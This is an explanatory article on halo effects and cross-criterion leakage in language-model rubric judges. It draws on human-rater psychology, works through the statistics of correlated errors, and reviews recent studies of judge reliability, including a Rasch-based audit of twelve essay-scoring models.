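# Halo effects and cross-criterion leakage in language-model judges that score rubrics

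## Rubric judges, the halo effect and the case for independent verdicts

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses, usually from another language model. Developers use these judges to score benchmarks and to provide the reward signal in training, especially for writing, advice and open-ended analysis, where no program can check the answer. Many judges use a rubric, a written list of criteria for what a good response should contain or avoid. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula, commonly an average, combines the verdicts into one score.

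Rubric scoring works as intended only if each verdict depends only on its own criterion. Human raters have trouble with this, a problem psychologists have studied for a century as the halo effect. An overall impression of a person or a piece of work, or one striking quality of it, influences the ratings of its other qualities. The halo effect is one form of cross-criterion leakage, which is any shift in the verdict on one criterion caused by something outside that criterion. How far anyone can trust a score that adds up many small checks depends on how much leakage there is in the judge's verdicts and how it gets there.

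### Scoring an answer against four criteria

Rubrics came to artificial intelligence from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit, they have a stated structure, they divide into "mutually independent units", and an evaluator can check each one independently and reproducibly. The survey also distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes/no question. The definition makes independence a design goal for the criteria, but testing is needed to establish whether a judge applies them independently.

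*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, for example, has 820 problems, 528 of them with their own rubrics, and a median of six "independently judged" criteria per problem. Under its guidelines, experts should write criteria that do not overlap, that together cover the whole ideal response, and that a judge can apply without seeing the reference answer. A criterion about the length of a side should therefore include the correct value, such as 12 metres, rather than only check whether the response calculates it. The judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1 and a confidence, and the response's score is the average of score times confidence across the criteria.

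A smaller case will do to show the mechanics. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why the Earth has seasons and gets this answer: "Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23.5 degrees. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun and gets steeper light and longer days, which is why July is hot in both Paris and Sydney." A rubric for the question might hold four yes/no criteria:

1. The answer names the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons.
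2. The answer explains how the tilt changes the sunlight that a hemisphere receives.
3. The answer contains no factual error.
4. The answer rejects the common belief that seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun.

A careful marker gives yes, yes, no, no. The last two criteria fail because July is midwinter in Sydney and the answer never mentions distance. The score is two out of four, or 0.5.

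A developer can get these verdicts from a model in two ways. In isolated judging, the developer makes four separate calls, each containing the question, the whole answer and one criterion, and the model returns each verdict without access to the other three. In joint judging, one call contains the question, the answer and all four criteria, and the model writes the four verdicts in a row. Each word a language model writes depends on everything before it, so in joint judging the fourth verdict depends on the first three as well as on the answer. Joint judging takes less computation because the model processes the answer once instead of four times.

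Suppose the judge returns a yes on criterion 3. It may simply have made a mistake about which hemisphere Sydney lies in. The yes may also be due to leakage, if the answer's fluency, precise figure and correct main point have pushed up the verdict on the Sydney claim. Both causes produce the same verdict, so telling them apart takes many responses or, better, an experiment. Researchers studying human raters ran into this difficulty early.

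### Halo in human raters

The term halo goes back to Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). The paper starts from a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, in which estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly and very evenly. Military ratings followed the same pattern. Among 137 aviation cadets, ratings for intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character (0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), although the raters had been told to judge each quality independently. Thorndike thought such figures "too high and too even". The evenness is more telling, because intelligence may well go with leadership, but it is hard to see why it should go with physique almost as closely.

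Still, this inference depends on a guess about how closely the qualities go together in the men themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations of this kind cannot show that the effect exists. People with pleasant personalities may actually be better looking on average, or raters may differ in their standards. For example, a football player may like a hearty manner and brawn, while a drama student may like wit and a lean look. If heartiness tends to occur with brawn, and wit with leanness, both students will produce correlated ratings of likability and looks even if neither judgment influenced the other.

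They therefore recorded two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly pronounced accent in English. In one he was warm, encouraging class discussion and setting work that students seemed to like. In the other he was cold, and explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Of 118 students at the University of Michigan, half saw each version. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm instructor averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. A substantial majority of the warm group found his appearance appealing, and a substantial majority of the cold group found it irritating. His mannerisms divided the groups in the same way. His accent irritated about half of the warm group and an overwhelming majority of the cold group.

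He might have smiled more when he played the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the recordings without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms nearly the same in both. The silent recordings could not rule out a difference in his accent, so the result for accent is a little less secure. Because the design held appearance and mannerisms constant and changed something else, it could show that the change affected their ratings, which a correlation cannot show.

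The students did not know this had happened. Most of those asked whether their liking for him had influenced their ratings said it had not. Students who had seen the cold version and were asked instead whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had influenced their liking said these had made them like him less. In fact, liking him less had lowered their ratings of those traits. A rater's explanation of a rating is therefore weak evidence of what produced it. The experiment was on people, but it is a reason to be cautious about the written justifications that judge models often attach to their verdicts.

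### Halo and real correlation

William Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981) helped establish a distinction that later work relies on. "True halo" is the correlation that actually exists between qualities of the people or things being rated, and "illusory halo" is the correlation the rater adds. "Real correlation" is a better term for the first, since it involves no error. In the seasons example, criteria 1 and 2 have a strong real correlation because a pupil who can explain what the tilt does to sunlight will nearly always name the tilt. A perfect judge's verdicts on them would therefore be correlated, and uncorrelated verdicts would indicate mistakes.

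Separating the two parts in practice has proved hard. In Murphy and Reynolds's *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people watched sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities shown were correlated, and rated them either immediately or after a delay. The real correlation had only a small influence on the correlation in the ratings, and only extreme differences in the tapes produced reliable differences in the ratings. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the real one was small. So when qualities are strongly correlated, a halo may not show up as excess correlation in the ratings.

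Some studies found "negative halo", in which ratings correlated less than the underlying qualities did. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed two of these studies and suggested that inaccurate ratings had masked the halo. Halo raises the correlation between ratings, while inaccuracy in each rating lowers it, and if the rater is inaccurate enough, the observed correlation falls below the real one. An observed correlation at or below the real one therefore does not show that a rater is free of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because nobody had resolved the confusion between the real and illusory parts of the correlation. The same objection applies to any study that only correlates a language model's criterion scores.

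Fisicaro and Lance (1990) set out three causal models of halo, which Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) summarise in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, a study of school writing tests. In the general impression model, the rater's overall view influences every rating. A sense that the seasons answer is good would raise the verdict on Sydney. In the salient dimension model, one conspicuous quality influences the other ratings. The exact figure of 23.5 degrees might make everything else in the answer look accurate. In the inadequate discrimination model, the rater fails to keep the criteria apart, and treats "explains the tilt" and "rejects the distance theory" as the same question, roughly whether the writer understands seasons.

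These models make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter spoils one quality of a response. If a general impression drives the ratings, damage to any quality that matters to that impression should lower all of them. If a salient dimension drives them, only damage to that dimension should spread to other ratings. If the cause is poor discrimination, damage should spread between criteria that are easy to confuse. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) report in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models of Halo Rater Error* that an earlier comparison in human raters favoured the general impression model, and they asked whether the rating context could change that. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?* found that a rater's halo errors were moderately stable when the rater judged the same people on the same stretch of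 performance again, and very unstable when those changed. This suggests that halo depends partly on the rating situation and is not a fixed habit of the rater.

### A rubric that produced its own halo

All three models place the cause in the rater or the thing being rated. Humphry and Heldsinger found a case where the rubric was the cause. Western Australia tested the narrative writing of about 87,000 pupils a year, and some 200 trained raters marked the scripts on nine criteria. Most criteria had the same scale, from 0 to 7, so the rubric formed a grid. Pupils' total scores clustered near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55 percent of pupils received the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The same pupils' reading and mathematics results had no such clusters.

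This looked like a halo effect, and an obvious possible cause was that raters had to give an overall judgment first, which could have set the level for the rest. Humphry and Heldsinger tested this by having each rater mark only one criterion, so that nine different people assessed each script and none knew the others' marks. The pattern persisted in this trial, which used 27 raters and 632 scripts. Since no rater was carrying a mark over from one criterion to the next, they examined the rubric and found that some of its descriptions overlapped. A story with "a beginning and a complication", which earned a 2 for form, almost by definition contained two connected ideas, which earned a 2 for organisation. They rewrote those passages and tested the revised rubric with 20 raters on 300 scripts, and the apparent halo shrank only modestly.

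A redesign that gave up the grid removed the heaps. A team read about 100 sample scripts and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, with seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The heaps had appeared in five successive years before the change. They were absent from the next version of the test, taken by about 72,000 pupils, and throughout the three years after the change. Humphry and Heldsinger propose that a scale with more levels than a rater can distinguish forces the rater to invent distinctions, and that the easiest way to do so is to repeat the mark from another criterion or fall back on a general view of the script.

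Besides changing the number of levels, the redesign replaced several criteria and split punctuation into two, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the grid, although simulations supported the researchers' account. Once criteria have different maximum marks, a uniform tendency to rate high or low no longer produces scores at multiples of nine. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence of independent marking than the heaps were of dependence. Better support comes from a separate study by the same researchers, in which scores from the new rubric correlated at .921 with a ranking that judges produced by comparing scripts in pairs.

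The middle trial is the most relevant to language-model judges because it tested isolated judging with human raters, and isolation did not eliminate the halo effect. Separate raters cannot pass verdicts to one another, but they can all read the same whole script and work from criteria whose wording or layout links the answers. Surplus levels should matter less for yes/no criteria than for five- or ten-point scales, but overlapping wording can affect both.

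### How leakage reaches a language-model judge

Something other than the criterion can influence a language-model judge's verdict in three ways, and it helps to know which of them a given design allows.

One source of the halo effect is the response as a whole, which the judge ordinarily sees in full. In an isolated call about the Sydney claim, the correct explanation of the tilt is still in the prompt and may raise the chance of a yes. This is the closest counterpart to the general impression behind the halo effect in people. Isolated judging doesn't remove this influence. To avoid it, the judge would have to see only the relevant sentence, and for a criterion such as "contains no factual error" there is no such sentence to pick out in advance.

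Surface features such as length, formatting and tone are another influence, present whether or not a criterion mentions them. If the chatbot had set out its explanation under headings with a confident summary, the correct verdicts on criteria 1 to 4 would all have been the same as before, but a judge that tends to pass longer or tidier responses would have passed more of them. An experimenter can test this influence separately from that of the whole response by changing the surface and keeping the content, or the reverse. Judging each criterion in isolation doesn't remove this influence either.

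The remaining route is through the other criteria in the prompt and the verdicts already written, so it exists only in joint judging. A list of criteria about scientific content may lead the judge to read a vague criterion as also being about scientific content. Two initial yes verdicts may make a third more likely simply because the model is continuing a text in which every answer so far has been yes. A run of passes could also make the model stricter on the next item. Judging each criterion in isolation removes this route completely. If a verdict changes when only the order of the criteria or the set of accompanying criteria changes, that is direct evidence that the rest of the prompt influenced it.

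Comparing isolated with joint judging therefore measures the effect of the shared prompt. If both give the same verdicts, those verdicts may still reflect a halo effect, because both modes present the whole response, including all its surface features.

### The decomposition argument and what it assumes

The case for splitting a judgment into criteria is that many small, separately checked criteria are more reliable than one overall rating. One reason is that "Does the answer name the tilt of the axis?" leaves less to the judge's taste than "How good is this answer out of ten?", and a failed criterion points to what went wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a shift across the field towards such checklists, and cite theoretical and empirical work in which they outperform single-number reward models. Patel and colleagues also describe atomic checks as a structural protection against the exploitation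 of heuristics, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without the substance.

The other part is statistical. Any verdict can be wrong, but across many verdicts the errors should largely cancel. In the seasons example, a judge might wrongly fail criterion 2 and wrongly pass criterion 3. Two of its four verdicts are wrong, but the total is still the correct 0.5. A judge under a strong halo also gets two verdicts wrong, but it wrongly passes both criteria 3 and 4, so its total is 1.0.

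The argument requires independent errors, which are easy to confuse with independent scores. Over a thousand answers about the seasons, correct verdicts on criteria 1 and 2 will correlate strongly. This correlation doesn't reduce accuracy, though it does mean that the rubric counts the Earth's tilt twice. Accuracy suffers when, for a given response, an error on one criterion makes an error in the same direction on another more likely.

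To see how much damage, write the verdict on criterion *i* as *v*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the correct verdict and *e*ᵢ is the judge's error. Suppose that across responses every error has variance *s*² (the usual measure of spread) and that any two errors have correlation *r*. The error in the average of *n* verdicts is the average of the *n* errors. To get its variance, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of size *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance *rs*². So:

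Variance of the mean error = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

When *r* = 0, this is *s*²/*n*, so the error of the average approaches zero as *n* grows. When *r* is above 0, the first term in the bracket still shrinks, but the second stays at *r* however many criteria there are.

It is often easier to think in terms of an effective number of criteria, the number of fully independent verdicts whose average would be just as precise. An average of *m* independent verdicts has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives:

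Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With 20 criteria and *r* = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The effective number is 20/6.7 = 2.99, so the 20 criteria are equivalent to about three independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here.

| Criteria in the rubric | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
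| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The formula treats all criteria as equally error-prone. *r* is the correlation between errors on different criteria, or the average if the correlation differs from pair to pair. It can't be read directly from correlations between scores, because those also include the real correlation between the criteria. Estimating *r* requires correct verdicts for comparison, or some substitute for them.

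### Bias that all verdicts share

To represent a halo in the same algebra, let each error be *e*ᵢ = *h* + *u*ᵢ, where *h* is a shift shared by all the verdicts on a particular response and *u*ᵢ is noise specific to one criterion. Averaging over the criteria reduces the noise but leaves *h* unchanged. Across many responses, *h* has variance *rs*², the term that would not shrink. For one particular response, *h* is a fixed error in the score. Running the judge again does not remove it, because the new verdicts will scatter around the same wrong value, possibly independently of each other. The decomposition argument therefore needs errors to be independent when measured from the correct verdict, not from the judge's own average verdict.

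A bias can also be the same for all responses. If a judge is too lenient by an average of *c* on every criterion, the expected squared error of the mean becomes *c*² + *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]. Increasing *n*, the number of criteria, does not reduce the *c*² term. If a judge scores each criterion 0.1 too high, the mean is also 0.1 too high, whether there are four criteria or 400.

A judge's constant leniency is fairly easy to handle. It cancels when the same judge compares two responses, and it can be estimated relative to other judges. Patel and colleagues found that their five judge models differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, and their scoring model subtracts a constant for each judge. Subtracting a constant does not remove a halo, because a halo varies with the response. It favours a polished answer with an error over a plain answer without one, so it can reverse a ranking.

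High agreement between judges does not reveal a halo effect either. The scores from those five judges correlated at .919 on average, which is good evidence that they respond to the same features of an answer. If they all respond to polish, they will agree about that too. Internal reliability can also mislead, because criteria that move together for the wrong reason make a test look more consistent. In Humphry and Heldsinger's data, the original rubric, the one with the three heaps, had a slightly higher index of internal reliability (0.96) than its replacement (0.94).

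### How much partial independence buys

Rubrics don't need perfect independence, because averaging verdicts reduces error at any correlation below 1, and reduces it substantially at moderate correlations. With *r* = 0.3, the average of 20 verdicts has an error variance of 0.335*s*², about a third of a single verdict's. The standard deviation of the error falls by 42 percent, compared with 78 percent under full independence. A rubric with this correlation therefore keeps just over half of the improvement that independent verdicts would give.

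Most of the gain comes from the first few criteria, though. At the same *r*, the variance falls to 0.44*s*² with five criteria, 0.37*s*² with ten, 0.335*s*² with 20 and 0.307*s*² with 100. After about ten, a developer who wants a more reliable total does better to reduce the correlation than to add criteria. Ten criteria with *r* = 0.15 give a variance of 0.235*s*², which is lower than any number of criteria can reach at *r* = 0.3. More criteria may still be worth adding to cover things the others miss.

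The reply also uses a single criterion verdict as its point of comparison, but the decomposition argument is about an overall rating, which has its own error variance. Suppose this variance is 0.5*s*² on the same scale, because an overall rating draws on the whole response and is steadier than any one narrow check. Four criteria are then enough to give a lower error variance if *r* = 0.3, but no number is enough if *r* = 0.5. Whether decomposition improves accuracy thus depends on the error correlation and on the accuracy of the overall rating it replaces, both of which vary with the judge and the task.

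This arithmetic doesn't help someone who uses each criterion's verdicts separately. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot gets facts wrong will look at criterion 3 across many answers, where errors on other criteria can't offset a halo. If polished writing leads the judge to say yes in some cases where the correct verdict is no, the factual problem will look smaller than it is, and smallest in the best-written answers.

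## Correlations between criterion scores

Suppose a judge checks 100 answers against two yes/no criteria. It passes 40 answers on both, fails 40 on both, and gives the other 20 one pass and one fail, ten each way. The two sets of verdicts correlate at 0.6. A faultless judge would produce these figures if good answers tended to meet both criteria and bad answers neither. A judge with a strong halo could produce them even if the two qualities were unrelated, with 25 answers truly belonging in each of the four combinations. It would do so by getting one verdict wrong on 30 of the 50 answers that meet only one criterion, turning 15 into double passes and 15 into double fails. The correlation and pass rates would then match the faultless judge's, even though 15 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

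With each verdict again written as *v* = *t* + *e*, the covariance of the verdicts on two criteria *i* and *j* has four parts:

Cov(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) = Cov(*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) + Cov(*t*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) + Cov(*e*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) + Cov(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

The first part is the real correlation, expressed as a covariance. The second and third arise when a real quality causes an error on another criterion, as when a correct account of the Earth's tilt leads the judge to pass the claim about Sydney. The last comes from errors that occur together, and it is the part that limits the benefit of averaging. The judge's scores give only the total, so a researcher needs another source to estimate the first part.

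Even a good estimate of the correlation between two criterion scores cannot show which criterion influenced the other. The correlation is the same whether fluency raised the accuracy score or accuracy raised the fluency score. It also cannot show whether the influence came from the response as a whole, from its surface features or from the other criteria in the prompt.

### Human scores as a benchmark

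The simplest estimate of the real correlation between two criteria is the correlation between human scores on them for the same responses. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024; NLG stands for natural language generation) compared this with the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores. The comparison used SummEval, a collection of news summaries that human experts had scored for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. GPT-3.5 analyzed and then rated one quality at a time, and each score was the average of 20 ratings.

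Most of the correlations between GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities were significantly higher than the corresponding correlations between human scores. In some cases, such as fluency and relevance, the model's scores for one quality matched human scores for a different quality better than human scores for the same quality. Hu and colleagues read the model's analyses and found that it had commented on qualities the prompt had not asked about. Because the model wrote these comments before the rating, they could have influenced it.

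Human scores are an imperfect benchmark for two reasons, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. Human raters also have a halo, so the real correlation may be lower than the human one, and the comparison may understate the judge's halo. Random noise lowers any correlation, so the comparison may overstate the judge's halo if the human scores are noisier. If two qualities truly correlate at *R*, and the scores have reliabilities *a* and *b* (the share of their variance that is not noise), the observed correlation is *R*√(*ab*). If *R* is 0.7, raters with a reliability of 0.5 on both qualities would show a correlation of 0.35, while a judge with a reliability of 0.95 would show 0.67, with no halo in either case. Averaging 20 ratings removes much of the random noise from a model's scores, so some of the gap on SummEval could be due to steadier scoring.

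The results for other models could reflect either a stronger halo or less noise, since both would raise the correlations between a model's criterion scores. GPT-4 agreed with the human scores better than GPT-3.5 did, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, yet Hu and colleagues judged that it confused the criteria more severely. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging, had the lowest agreement, at 0.34, and also confused the criteria badly, which is harder to attribute to low noise. Hu and colleagues treated these results as preliminary and based their main argument on experiments with altered texts.

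### Discriminant validity on Arena-Hard Auto

In psychological testing, a set of measures has discriminant validity if measures of supposedly different qualities give detectably different results. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested for discriminant validity on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. For each query, a judge compares a model's response with that of a fixed baseline model.

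Feuer and colleagues asked the judge to compare the two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with a short justification for each, and told it not to mix criteria. The judge then considered how much weight each criterion deserved for the query and gave an overall verdict. It wrote all six verdicts in one pass, so this was joint judging with an overall rating at the end. The researchers converted the verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5.

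In the setting that Feuer and colleagues examined most closely, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. A rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. Because no correlation can exceed 1, each judge's correlation on those pairs must have been above 0.72. Factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying variables that could account for a set of scores, gave a similar result. The five criteria behaved almost like a single criterion, which Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse.

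These correlations are so high that some leakage seems likely, particularly between criteria as different as safety and style. But the study has no human scores for the same comparisons, and its design would produce high correlations even with a good judge. The models ranged from OPT-125m, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125m's responses will usually be worse than GPT-4's on nearly every criterion, and a few such extreme cases can raise every correlation.

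The rubric's wording also links the criteria. Its description of correctness includes the statement that "short answers typically score higher on correctness", and its description of conciseness repeats this with the last word changed. Correctness also includes following any instructions on style. A judge that applied this rubric faithfully would therefore give related verdicts, much as Humphry and Heldsinger's raters did when the descriptions of form and organisation overlapped.

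Feuer and colleagues go beyond raw correlations with an index they call psychometric validity, which combines internal consistency with discriminant validity. Internal consistency is the extent to which scores on one criterion agree across questions. They measure it with Cronbach's alpha, a standard index whose maximum is 1, and most criteria reached at least 0.9. For discriminant validity they use two ratios. The cross-loading ratio divides the strength of a criterion's link to its own underlying variable by the strength of its strongest link to any other. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between scores on different criteria by the typical correlation between scores on the same criterion:

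Ratio for criteria *i* and *j* = *r*ᵢⱼ / √(*r*ᵢᵢ*r*ⱼⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the average absolute correlation between items (the benchmark's questions) scored on criterion *i* and items scored on criterion *j*, and *r*ᵢᵢ and *r*ⱼⱼ are the averages within each criterion. If correctness scores on different questions correlate at 0.50, style scores also correlate at 0.50, and correctness correlates with style at 0.48, the ratio is 0.96. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the measures overlap too much to count as separate.

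This ratio deals with the noise problem in the SummEval comparison, because noise lowers both the numerator and the denominator. It does not account for real correlation between criteria, so if models that answer more correctly also write better, even a perfect judge will produce a ratio near 1. The composite index has a further problem because it rises with internal consistency, which a halo can increase. The paper's main text averages the index's three components equally, but the appendix gives a different formula with a penalty for missing scores, so the index is better for comparing settings within the study than as an absolute measure.

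Schematic adherence, their other index, measures how well the criterion scores account for the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fit an equation that predicts the overall verdict *o* from the five criterion scores *f*₁ to *f*₅:

*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*₅*f*₅ + *ε*

The *β*s are the weights that fit best and *ε* is what the equation fails to predict. They fit a second version that adds squares and products of the scores, and take whichever version explains more of the variance in the overall verdicts. The rest is unexplained variance:

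| Judge | Reasoning before the verdict | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Not applicable | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Not applicable | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B | No | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Yes | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | No | 87.4–90.5% |

The unexplained variance of over 90 percent shows that this judge's overall verdict had little to do with the criterion verdicts it had just written. This is a serious fault, but it is not a halo effect, because a judge that gave every criterion the same score as its overall impression would have no unexplained variance.

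Technical failures may account for some of the unexplained variance. When the researchers' program could not read a verdict, it recorded "no preference". This happened with 13 to 21 percent of criterion verdicts from DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, depending on the setting, and with fewer than one in a thousand from GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest unexplained variance.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses as one number, the criterion ratings explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the overall ratings. Averages over hundreds of questions can therefore agree almost perfectly even when individual verdicts do not, so a correlation between criteria means little unless one knows whether it was calculated across responses or across whole models.

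Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they conclude that joint scoring did not cause the failures. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because a stable ranking is compatible with any change in how closely the criteria correlate within individual responses, which is where cross-criterion leakage would appear.

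### Residual correlation

Residual correlation comes closer to isolating the judge's contribution, because it estimates each response's quality and removes it before correlating anything. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers developed for panels of human raters. For an essay marked on several criteria, the model states that

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

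*P*ₖ is the probability that the judge awards score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. A better essay raises the odds of the higher score, while a more severe judge, a harder criterion or a larger step between the two scores lowers them. Fitting these quantities to all the scores at once gives an expected score for every combination of essay, judge and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, usually rescaled by how much scores of that kind tend to vary.

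In the invented example below, two judges each mark four essays for organisation and grammar. It leaves out the logarithms and the rescaling, and the expected scores already allow for each judge's severity. The first number in each cell is for organisation and the second is for grammar.

| Essay | Expected | Judge X gives | X's residuals | Judge Y gives | Y's residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
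| A | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | +1, +1 | 9, 8 | +1, +1 |
| B | 6, 5 | 5, 4 | −1, −1 | 5, 6 | −1, +1 |
| C | 5, 4 | 6, 4 | +1, 0 | 6, 3 | +1, −1 |
| D | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

Judge X's errors on organisation and grammar tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.71 between the residuals. For Judge Y that correlation is exactly 0, so knowing that Y has overrated an essay's organisation gives no information about its error on grammar. The judges appear to have much the same problem if only the raw scores are compared, because these correlate at 0.96 for X and 0.85 for Y. Judge Y is as inaccurate as Judge X, or slightly more so.

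This method can also either overstate or understate halo. This version of the model gives each essay a single number for quality, so it cannot represent good organisation going with good argument more closely than either goes with spelling. If that pattern is real, some real correlation stays in the residuals and can be mistaken for halo. But a halo that all the judges share disappears from the residuals. If every judge overrates an elegant essay on every criterion, the model's estimate of its quality is simply too high. Residual correlation therefore mostly reflects how one judge's overall view of an essay differs from the panel's.

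### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to 12 language models from four providers, using 2,377 essays from two public collections. 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM has five criteria, called competencies, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The other 1,400 were English school essays from ASAP, a 2012 scoring competition in which two trained raters had marked every essay.

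Each judge scored every essay three times, except that a provider withdrew one model partway through the study, leaving 11 judges for the English essays. For ENEM, each call returned all five competency scores, so the judging was joint. The prompt limited replies to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for reasoning before the scores.

Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, set the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data and lists the later departures from that plan. No outside party confirmed the plan's date, and the work is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in August 2026.

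On the ENEM essays, the raw correlations between a judge's competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Controlling for essay quality, severity and difficulty removed a large part of this correlation, but not all of it. The residual correlations, averaged over the ten pairs of competencies for each judge, had a mean of 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

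The differences between judges are more informative than the average. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two Meta models, both scored 0.38 on a standard index of agreement with the human marks, but their residual correlations were 0.38 and 0.16, respectively. A developer who compared them only on agreement would have missed this difference. Newer models did not always have lower residual correlations. Nova 2 Lite's was nearly double the 0.25 of its predecessor, Nova Lite.

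Other statistics in the audit confirm that the scores on one essay were not independent. The Rasch model assumes that they are independent once it has accounted for quality, severity and difficulty. If so, infit, which measures how much scores vary around the values the model predicts, should be close to 1. Sunkavalli found values from 0.11 to 0.78, meaning that the scores varied less than predicted, and therefore calls the model a descriptive summary. The residual correlation also fell when each competency was scored in a separate call, which suggests that the shared prompt caused part of it.

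### Whether the judges exceeded human raters

The registered hypothesis was that judges would show more halo than trained human raters. For the human comparison, Sunkavalli used the two ASAP essay sets with separate trait scores, sets 7 and 8. The trained raters' residual correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and were 0.26 on set 8, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' mean of 0.264 was 0.116 higher, just over the registered margin of 0.10.

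This compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones, under different rubrics. After an independent reviewer raised the problem, Sunkavalli had the 11 remaining judges score sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model per set to judges and people together. The direction reversed:

| Comparison | Language-model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
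| Judges on ENEM, people on ASAP | Mean 0.264 (range 0.15–0.49) | 0.00–0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on ASAP set 7 | Median 0.19 (range 0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on ASAP set 8 | Median 0.37 (range 0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On set 7, no judge exceeded either human rater. On set 8, only two judges exceeded the human rater with the lower value, and none exceeded the one with the higher value.

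The human raters' marks were the same in both analyses, but their residual correlations on set 7 rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 because the calibration changed. The calibration is the set of raters whose scores the statistical model uses to estimate essay quality. Suppose both human raters admire a story and, after allowing for their usual severity, give it two points more on every trait than the language models do. If the calibration includes only the two human raters, the extra two points are counted as part of the story's quality, and the residuals are zero. If it also includes 11 language models, the human raters raise the average by only about 0.3 points (two raters times two points, divided by 13). Each human rater then has a residual of about +1.7 on every trait, which counts as halo.

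Sunkavalli reports the sensitivity to calibration but does not describe this mechanism. The mechanism follows from how the model works, however, and is consistent with another result in the audit. On the ENEM essays, where one set of pooled human marks was compared with those of 12 judges, the human marks had a residual correlation of 0.48, almost as high as the worst judge's. If the mechanism is right, neither comparison was fair. The first favoured the human raters by letting them define quality for themselves, and the ENEM comparison penalised them for disagreeing with a majority of language models. A human rater who correctly saw merit that the models missed would score as badly on this measure as one with a real halo effect.

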